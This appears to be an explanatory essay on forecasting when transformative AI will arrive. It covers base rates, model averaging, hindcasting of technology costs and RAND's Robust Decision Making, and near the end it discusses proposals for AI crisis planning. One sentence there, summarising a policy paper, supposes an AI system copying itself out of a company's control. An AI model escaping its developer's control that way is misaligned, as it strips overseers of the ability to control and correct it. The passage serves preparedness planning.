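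The table also understates how much the catch-all changes the average, because the table's periods are so broad. A catch-all has its greatest effect at the extremes, such as arrival within the next year or after 2100, where the listed models may have almost no probability.

If the funder gives 20% weight to a catch-all for the case where all the models are wrong, the probability of arrival by 2030 must be between 19% and 39%. It is 19% if arrival by 2030 is impossible in that case, and 39% if it is certain. This range is wide enough that the probability the funder assigns to arrival by 2030 in that case deserves some thought.

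### Filling the catch-all from a base rate

One way to fill the catch-all is to ignore the models and ask how long people have already tried. The standard formula is Laplace's rule, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On those assumptions, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). After n failures, the probability of m more is therefore

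(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Researchers have worked on AI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, without producing transformative AI. The chance of 14 more years of failure, to the end of 2040, is 71/85, so the chance of success in that time is 14/85, about 16%. For the four years to the end of 2030, the chance of success is 4/75, about 5%.

The rule has an obvious defect. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and no sensible person in 1956 would have believed that. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", which concerns artificial general intelligence, keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. Davidson based his choices on rough comparisons, such as how often new technologies transform society and how long mathematicians take to prove notable conjectures.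 If the first-trial chance is f, the chance of success within m trials after n failures becomes

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With f at 1/300, the chance of success by the end of 2040 falls from 16% to 4%.

The usual objection to such rules is that their starting date is arbitrary. Someone could count from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on a proposed mechanical computer, or from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by a wide margin.

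| Research began in | Success by 2040, Laplace's rule | Success by 2040, first-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 7% | 3% |
| 1956 | 16% | 4% |
| 2012 | 48% | 4% |

Davidson's version largely answers this objection, because a forecaster who begins with a low chance learns little from a few decades of failure. But the forecast then depends on the first-year chance instead. With a 1956 start, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives 8% and one of 1/1,000 gives 1%, and the historical comparisons are too loose to show which is better.

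The unit of trial is also partly arbitrary. Counting months instead of years only raises Laplace's figure from 16.5% to 16.7%. Counting research effort changes it much more. If the next 14 years contain as much AI research as the past 70, the chance of success by 2040 is about 50%. Davidson tried defining trials by calendar years, by growth in research effort and by growth in computing power. There is a good case for using effort, since ideas come from people working rather than from time passing. But a forecaster who uses it has to predict how much research there will be, which requires some of the modelling that a base rate was supposed to avoid.

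If the funder used Laplace's rule with calendar years to fill its catch-all, its forecast would be 20%, 29% and 51%. It decides against this partly because a base rate doesn't reflect how capable AI systems have become. Model C also consists of base rates already, so using another one would bring back a model that is assumed to be inadequate in the catch-all case. The funder's 25%, 25% and 50% are still a guess, but switching to Laplace's rule would lower the chance of arrival by 2030 by only four percentage points.

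### Limiting the weight of any single argument

A catch-all limits how much a forecaster trusts a probability, but it does much less to weaken an argument based on an enormous payoff. Suppose a reliable grant does 50 units of good, while a chain of reasoning gives another grant a 0.1% chance of doing a million, for an expected value of 1,000 units. Allowing a 50% chance that the reasoning is worthless cuts this to 500, still ten times as much as the reliable grant.

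Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in his 2014 essay "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking". A sequence thinker breaks a decision into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several points of view and limits the weight of each, giving less to the more uncertain ones. No single line of argument can outweigh all the others, however large a number it produces. A cluster thinker might turn down the speculative grant if experience with similar grants, expert opinion and common sense all count against it.

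Karnofsky distrusts huge estimates. According to a summary on the EA Forum, he thinks that when uncertainty is high, a very high expected value probably reflects an unseen bias in the calculation. Someone who compares many speculative arguments and acts on the one with the largest estimate is likely to pick one with a large mistake in it.

Sometimes a single strange argument is right and everyone else is wrong, and the cap will make a cluster thinker slow to act on it. The proposal also gives no rule for where to set the cap or how to count arguments. Five considerations derived from one graph would get five shares of the weight unless someone noticed the connection. For probabilities, the funder's average already contains a cap. With a 20% catch-all, each model has a weight of 27%, so no model can add more than 27 percentage points to the chance of early arrival.

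### How the AI 2027 forecasters adjust their models

The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish their models' outputs and, separately, their all-things-considered forecasts, which reflect what they believe. The difference between the two shows how one group handles doubt about its own models.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave the models' original dates for a superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives the adjusted dates, which also account for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. The adjusted dates were later in all three sets of forecasts.

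| Forecaster | Medians from the models, April 2025 | All-things-considered median | All-things-considered 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch's general reason for such adjustments, given in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, is that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland explains that he moved his date later because of "unknown unknowns" in that specific model.

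With Lifland's median settings, the replacement model of December 2025 forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old time-horizon model. Revised inputs account for about two of those years, and changes to how the model worked account for the other three. The old model left out the computing power that experiments use. It also assumed, without the forecasters realising it, that software progress never gets harder, and its code contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

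Lifland adjusted the new model's forecast as well. He moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly because the model left out possible shortages of training data. He moved his 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the forecast in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. He thought his intuitions, which favoured earlier dates, were probably wrong, but he still gave them some weight.

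Their adjustments sometimes move the dates earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that by January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier. He expected faster progress once coding was automated because the model omitted AI's help in designing and making chips and AI's effects on the wider economy.

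In August 2026, AI Futures Project published another round of forecasts. Lifland again moved his forecast later, but by less than he had with the AI 2027 model, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier.

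### Whether these adjustments are principled

A critic could call these adjustments unprincipled, because the forecasters build a detailed model and then replace its answer with one they like better, using no stated formula. One of the forecasters, in a reply published by AI Futures Project, attributed the largest difference between his adjustments and Kokotajlo's to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is leading.

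Reporting a model's output as one's own belief is worse, though, because it gives the model no chance of being wrong. Forecasters also have reason to expect unknown errors to push a near date later, because a forecast of arrival in three years can be too late by at most three years but too early by decades. A forecaster who would have guessed a later date without the model should therefore move some way back towards that guess, as the formula of Ord and colleagues requires.

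Halstead's adjustment fits that formula with more than one catch-all. A 20% catch-all in which an automated coder had a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 40% chance by January 2035 would give his figures of 60% and 80%. So would a catch-all of one third with chances of 40% and 60%. Readers therefore can't tell from his published numbers whether he doubts the model strongly or only mildly, so they can't argue with how much he doubts it. The forecasters could fix this by publishing the size of the catch-all separately from the probabilities within it.

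The record of these adjustments is still too thin to show that they improve forecasts. Lifland now thinks his adjusted date of 2030 for the superhuman coder looks better than his model's date of December 2028, but that comparison relies on later models, not on the event itself. New evidence can also move a forecast as far as the adjustment does. In April, AI Futures Project reported that faster progress than expected in the first months of 2026 had moved Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was about the same distance as his December adjustment, in the opposite direction.

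The weakest part of the practice is how it handles doubts that forecasters can already name. Forecasters can't model mistakes they don't know about, but they can model a shortage of training data. In December 2025 and again in August 2026, Lifland gave that shortage as a reason for moving his forecast later. When forecasters keep correcting in the same direction for the same stated reason, they should put the correction in the model, where other people can test it.

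### Counting the same doubt twice

Each doubt should affect the forecast only once. If the funder gave every model a 30% chance of being wrong and then added a 20% catch-all to the average for the same reasons, the models would keep only 56% of the weight. The other 44% would go to the funder's guess about what happens if the models are wrong.

Evidence in favour of a forecast can be counted twice in the same way. Kokotajlo's one-month change came from comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which pointed to an automated coder in mid-2027. One of the measures he compared was how much AI speeds up AI software research. He had also drawn on an estimate of AI's effect on research labour when he set the coding uplift in his model, so the comparison and the model overlap somewhat as evidence.

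People who use somebody else's forecast also need to know which doubts it already includes. The all-things-considered dates from April 2025 already make some allowance for geopolitics, while those from August 2026 assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who expects governments to slow AI down should move the August 2026 dates later, but doing the same to the April 2025 dates might count the slowdown twice.

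The funder avoids this by recording where it has counted each doubt. Model B's spread covers uncertainty about how much computing power transformative AI requires, and Model A's dates include the time society needs to adopt the technology. The catch-all covers the failure of present methods, a long war or ban, an unexpectedly cheap method, and mistakes that nobody has thought of. With the doubts divided this way, the funder adopts 24%, 32% and 45% as its forecast.

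## Using past errors to set the width of a forecast

The funder chose the size of its catch-all by judgement. When people have made many similar forecasts, a forecaster can use their errors instead. If ten-year forecasts of a technology's cost have typically been wrong by a factor of two, the next one needs a range at least that wide, however confident its author feels.

### Hindcasting

Few people made ten-year forecasts decades ago by a method that anyone still uses, so forecasters usually have to build their own record. They do this by hindcasting:

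1. Choose a past date, such as 1980, and hide all the later data.
2. Apply the method to the data available at that date and forecast the years that followed.
3. Compare each forecast with what happened and record the error.
4. Repeat this for other starting dates, other forecast lengths and other technologies.

The errors of past forecasts set the interval for a new forecast with the same time horizon. If 80% of past five-year forecasts were within a factor of 1.7 of the actual cost, the 80% interval for a new five-year forecast runs from the forecast divided by 1.7 to the forecast multiplied by 1.7.

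Setting the width of a forecast by how closely a curve fits past data saves work, but it can make the interval too narrow, because the curve was drawn to fit those same data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies in which this happened.

### A formula for errors in cost forecasts

Farmer and Lafond hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. The cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year and that of American milk by about 2%, but the same simple model covers both:

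yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if an unlucky year leaves the cost 15% above its trend, the model's later forecasts start from that higher cost. Someone who had drawn a trend line through the data would instead expect the cost to return to that line.

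To forecast t years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue. New shocks then push the cost away from the forecast, and each year of them adds K² to the variance of the error. The average itself is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast. Together these give

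error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15. With ten past changes, the variance at five years is 0.15² × (5 + 2.5), or 0.17. Its square root is 0.41, and since the model uses logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^0.41, or 1.5. At ten years, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10), or 0.45, and the typical error is a factor of 2. If a module costs $100 today and μ is −0.10, the central forecast for ten years from now is $37, and one typical error in either direction gives a range of $19 to $72.

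At ten years, the accumulated shocks and the mistake in the trend contribute equally, because the forecast covers as many years as the record it is based on. At twenty years, the mistake in the trend contributes twice as much as the shocks.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record, which will sometimes show less variation than is typical of the technology. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, is therefore larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 9/7 with ten past changes and 2 with five.

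### What correlated shocks change

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts.

The formula assumes that each year's shock is unrelated to the last. In practice, a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

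nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where the v terms are independent and θ sets how much carries over. A θ of 0.63 gave errors of about the right size at nearly every forecast length. With K = 0.15 and m = 10, the typical errors become:

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 10 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.4 |
| 20 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 4.7 |

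The correction widens the interval without moving the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond used it and 33 years of data to forecast solar module prices from 2013 onward. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, but gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The value of 0.63 is less certain than it looks. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the technologies' own cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and they rejected that value because it predicted too few large errors. The higher value may therefore reflect something else that makes forecasts worse, such as occasional changes in the trend. This matters little for setting interval widths for similar technologies, but it is a reason for caution about other kinds. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, so one surprising decade for one chemical worsens dozens of them.

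A different cost model would probably not have avoided the errors. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested it against simple extrapolation over time and found it only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

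### Experts and simple cost models

Farmer and Lafond's method uses none of what engineers know about a technology. Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon tested whether that knowledge helps in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They compared experts' earlier forecasts of energy costs with hindcasts from four simple models, which related cost either to time or to the amount installed. They checked both against the actual 2019 costs of six technologies. These were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of cell for making hydrogen, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

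The researchers mainly checked how often the actual cost fell between a forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles, which should happen 90% of the time. It happened much more often for the models than for the experts. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. For forecasts of 2030 costs, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

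This fits other evidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The comparison between models and experts covered only six related technologies, and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, warns against concluding that models beat experts in general. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are. The experts gave their forecasts between 2007 and 2016, but the researchers chose the models later, when it was already known that solar costs had kept falling.

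The models' ranges did better than the experts', but both methods' central forecasts overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of more than eleven years, progress was instead slightly slower than predicted. A forecaster therefore can't correct for bias by always shifting the central forecast in the same direction, and widening the interval is safer.

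### Predicting whether a technology will exist

Cost forecasts are easy to score because they are numbers. For a technology that does not exist yet, the forecaster has to predict whether and when it will appear.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, with at least four judging each prediction. A prediction counted as true if a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, in any country. The scientists could also give partial credit.

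The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication proved correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields did. One suggested explanation is that computers were already following steady trends in 1967.

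The score of 0.76 is encouraging, but it can't set the width of a forecast. Kott and Perconti discarded vague predictions and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "this may be possible if research succeeds" became a flat claim that the technology would exist. This makes it impossible to check whether the forecasters were too confident or not confident enough. Kott and Perconti also left out new technologies that nobody had predicted, which they regard as the study's most serious limitation. The study was published in 2018, so the scientists were judging predictions for 2020 two years early.

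The scoring also gave no credit for getting the date right. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that armed drones would exist by 2020, and they appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would have counted the prediction as true, but Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe, would have counted it as false. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so the drones would have had to appear between 2014 and 2026. By this standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

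The funder's problem is about dates, so the 14% is more relevant than the 76%. A 2026 forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2040 would count as a success if the technology arrived between about 2036 and 2044. If such forecasts do no better than other long-range technology forecasts, this one has roughly a one in seven chance of success.

### The record on AI

People have forecast the arrival of advanced AI for decades, but those forecasts can't supply a set of errors. The 95 predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate the problem. If someone predicted in 1970 that machines would match people by 1990, the prediction was at least 36 years too early, and the full error is still unknown. A prediction of 2060 can't be scored yet. The only errors observed so far come from forecasts that were too early, so a forecaster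 who relied on them would conclude that all such forecasts are too early.

Forecasters do have results on narrower questions. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for the end of 2025 found the median close to the outcome on mathematics and machine-learning tasks, but the results on other questions were mixed:

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
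| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use, and overestimated public concern and progress in software. Some of the Cybench error came from predictions about what companies would report rather than about AI's abilities. Several forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a system that excels at hacking tasks would attract scrutiny.

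Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its systems. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Those probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. On biological threats, many forecasters doubted that AI could meaningfully help people without expertise, but Epoch AI thinks it now can.

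The largest error was on revenue, where the outcome of $30.4 billion was nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters simply multiplied the starting figure, the correct one would have raised their median to about $22 billion. The outcome was still 40% higher than that, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

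Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, came third in the survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she expected too much progress on nearly every test and far too little revenue. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low by a factor of 1.8. For December 2026, she gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of revenue below $60 billion and a 20% chance of revenue above $300 billion. This range is wide enough to include another error of the same size in either direction, though she may not have used her earlier error to set it.

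Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on four questions. When AI improves faster than people expect, its scores on several tests are likely to exceed the forecasts together. The four errors are therefore not independent, and may provide little more evidence than one error would.

### How far past errors carry over to transformative AI

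Forecasters get a new figure for the cost of solar panels every year, but transformative AI arrives only once, so there are no yearly changes from which to estimate K. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Tests of AI systems can't provide a record of ten-year forecasts, because leading tests often stop being useful within two years of release, when the best systems reach the top scores.

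The technology records are also a favourable selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond's results held when they removed half of the remaining 53 at random, but that check can't detect the effect of the selection, because all 53 had been kept for their clearly falling costs. The database also couldn't include technologies that never reached the market, because they have no prices.

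The error formula gives another reason why a good record on short-term questions is weak evidence of skill on long-term ones. When the trend is estimated from ten past changes, error in that estimate accounts for only 9% of the error variance in a one-year forecast, but half at ten years and two-thirds at twenty. Someone who forecasts next year's test scores well has therefore shown that they can handle yearly shocks, but has shown little about how well they estimate the trend. The formula also assumes that the true trend stays the same, whereas much of the disagreement about transformative AI is about whether it will.

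Past errors are more useful for the parts of a model that someone measures regularly. The funder's Model B depends on the price of computing power. Suppose this price halves every two and a half years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and by their fitted line, K would be about 0.23. With ten past changes and correlated shocks, the typical error after ten years is then a factor of about 4. This equals two halvings, so it would move Model B's date by five years if nothing else changed.

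The funder can check whether Model B's row already allows for this. A bell curve centred on Model B's median of late 2038, with a standard deviation of five years, gives a 6% chance of arrival by 2030 and about a one-third chance of arrival after 2040. Model B gives 15% and 40%, so its row is already wider than price errors alone would justify. The funder leaves the row unchanged and keeps its forecast of 24%, 32% and 45%.

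How much computing power transformative AI requires is a much larger source of doubt. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the forecast could be wrong by ten halvings, or 25 years. The funder has no past errors to measure this doubt with, because nobody has been able to compare an estimate of the requirement with the true figure.

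## Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

The funder now has a forecast for transformative AI but still has to choose what to pay for. One option is the research institute that takes ten years to build. The funder can look for the futures in which the institute would fail, rather than asking whether it suits the most likely future.

### Models that nobody treats as predictions

Bankes's exploratory modelling came out of a decade of arguments at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, everyone knew which forces would fight there. Sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant for insight. The sceptics asked how a model could provide insight if nobody trusted its predictions.

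Bankes responded by distinguishing consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system into one best description, and once people have checked it against reality, they can use it in place of the system. An exploratory model only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions.

The analyst picks the runs of an exploratory model to cover the range of assumptions, not in proportion to their probability, even though the runs can look just like those of a Monte Carlo simulation. If 20% of the runs end badly, that does not mean the chance of a bad outcome is 20%.

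Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*, describe two ways of choosing model runs. In open exploration, the analyst spreads the runs across the whole range of possibilities. In directed search, an algorithm searches for particular cases, such as the worst outcome a plan could have. Halim and colleagues, for example, looked for the developments that would most damage European ports in the container trade. Open exploration gives a broader picture, but it usually tests a few plans chosen in advance, so it can miss better ones when many choices interact and the goals conflict.

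### The steps of Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is RAND's method for using exploratory models to choose between plans. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward, because it begins with a plan and ends with the future. Analysts work through these steps with the people who have to make the decision:

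1. List the uncertainties, the available actions, the relations that connect them to results (usually a computer model), and the measures of success.
2. Propose one or more plans, often starting with the current one.
3. Run each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record where it misses its goals.
4. Find out what the failures have in common.
5. Revise the plans to deal with those conditions, and run them again.
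6. Show the trade-offs between the plans that remain.

The funder can try this with a very small model. The institute would start work in 2027 and be complete ten years later, with 100 researchers. The funder doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, which could be any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2056, or how many researchers the institute will have before it is complete, which could be anywhere from 0 to 50. The funder wants at least 130 researcher-years of work before transformative AI arrives. If the unfinished institute had 20 researchers and transformative AI arrived after five years, they would do only 100 researcher-years of work, and the plan would fail.

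The funder draws 1,000 random combinations, spread evenly over both ranges. The plan fails in 200 of them.

### Describing the failures in a few conditions

Scenario discovery looks for a short rule, usually of two or three conditions, that covers most of the failed runs, because a list of all 200 is hard to plan around. The funder's rule might be that transformative AI arrives before 2036 and the unfinished institute has fewer than 30 researchers. This rule covers 180 of the 1,000 runs, and the plan fails in 150 of those.

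Analysts give such a rule two scores. Coverage is the share of all failures that the rule picks out, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Density is the share of the picked runs that are failures, here 150 of 180, or 83%. The plan fails in only 6% of the other 820 runs.

| Rule | Runs picked | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival before 2037 | 333 | 195 | 98% | 59% |
| Arrival before 2036 and fewer than 30 researchers | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
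| Arrival before 2032 and fewer than 26 researchers | 87 | 87 | 44% | 100% |

A stricter rule usually has higher density but lower coverage, and no formula determines how much of one to give up for the other. The rule also has to be simple. A rule with nine conditions might improve both density and coverage, but few people could remember all nine, let alone watch for them.

The funder could find its rule by looking at a graph if there were only two uncertainties, but with 20 or 30 it would need an algorithm. A common choice, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off whichever side leaves the highest share of failures in the box. The analyst then chooses one box from the whole series.

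The funder can also use its rule to improve the plan. It can't control when transformative AI arrives, but it can hire sooner. Suppose it rents offices and guarantees at least 30 researchers from the first day. The revised plan fails in about 110 of 1,000 new runs with 30 to 50 researchers. In all of those failures, transformative AI arrives before the middle of 2031, which is too soon for any version of the institute to do much.

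### When the probabilities come in

The funder has not needed probabilities so far, but it needs them to decide whether early hiring is worth the cost. Suppose early hiring costs an extra $10 million, and meeting the research target is worth $100 million to the funder. In the futures that fit the rule, early hiring cuts the failure rate from 83% to 37%, which is worth $46 million. In other futures it makes very little difference. Early hiring is therefore worth paying for if the futures that fit the rule have a combined probability above 10/46, or about 22%.

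That question is much easier to answer than when transformative AI will arrive. If the funder thinks slow hiring is 60% likely without the guarantee, early hiring passes the test only if the chance of arrival before 2036 is at least 36%. Assuming half of each model's probability for 2031–2040 falls before 2036, that chance is 68% under Model A, 38% under Model B and 15% under Model C, so early hiring passes under Models A and B but not C.

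The 37% figure is based on arrival dates spread evenly up to 2036. Model A puts most of its early probability before 2031, and if the technology arrives that soon, even early hiring often comes too late to help. Using each model's own dates, early hiring is worth about $13 million under Model A, $11 million under Model B and $5 million under Model C, so the case for it is not much stronger under Model A than under Model B. Whether the funder should pay $10 million for it depends on how the funder decides when the models' estimates support different choices.

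A RAND study of terrorism insurance shows why it can help to estimate probabilities late in an analysis. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded by guaranteeing insurers against very large losses, and in 2007 it debated whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

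The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing for uninsured buildings. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed the agencies' answer, because taxpayers would then be paying for those buildings. Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but many people doubted that it would do nothing. Congress renewed the guarantee. By RAND's own assessment, its analysis was a significant contribution to the debate.

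### A water plan in California

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency followed the whole procedure. The agency supplies water wholesale and treats wastewater in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to increase the use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but did not consider climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

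RAND built a computer model of the region's water and ran the plan to 2030 in 200 cases. The cases differed in their assumptions about the climate, how well the agency would meet its groundwater and recycling goals, the price of imported water, and the use of water-saving technology. For each case, the model added the cost of carrying out the plan to the cost of any water shortages. The agency defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above the best estimate behind the original plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

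RAND then looked for what those cases had in common and found that three of the six uncertain inputs mattered together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would do reasonably well.

The agency wanted to know what it had to do immediately and what it could put off. RAND compared the 2005 plan with six alternatives. Some had a fixed 25-year schedule. In the others, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had passed a set threshold.

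| Plan | Cases over the cost limit, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan | About 120 |
| The 2005 plan with five-yearly updates | About 30 |
| The same with more recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |
| The 2005 plan with every near-term improvement | Almost none |

RAND had no good cost figures for the improvements, so it ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out. The agency chose the third plan in the table, which avoided most of the failures without the effort of making every improvement at once.

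The table also shows that updating the plan removed about 90 failures, while the extra recycling and storage removed only about five more. A simulated agency takes corrective action whenever the gap passes the threshold, but a new board, a tight budget or a lawsuit may stop a real one from acting. The result therefore depends on the agency keeping its promise for 25 years, and whether it would keep it was not one of the six uncertain inputs.

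Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis helped the agency win support for the plan, even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because the method didn't require anyone to accept a climate forecast. But they did the analysis themselves, and they don't compare the agency with similar ones that planned in the usual way.

### Proposals to use these methods for AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to suggest scenarios worth preparing for, rather than optimising plans around a single estimate. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help them judge whether their own actions would affect it. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online essay, proposes applying the methods of deep uncertainty to AI policy as a whole, partly because it has to deal with people and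 technology as one system.

Frontier safety policies commit AI companies to certain safeguards once their systems reach certain capabilities. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Each company sets triggers for its own systems, in separate categories of danger. The policies have no clear trigger for, say, an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself.

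Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests plans across hundreds of plausible futures, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for the scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

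The registry could reveal that nobody had a plan for some scenario, or that two plans would interfere with each other. It would only compare written commitments, so somebody would still have to model their effects to judge whether a plan would work. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, since clear triggers limit their freedom of action and weaken their position in negotiations.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closer to a worked analysis in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They assembled 28 crisis scenarios covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI's use in biological and cyber attacks. For each type of crisis, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to cover every combination of answers. They then rated how much each government capability would help in each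 scenario.

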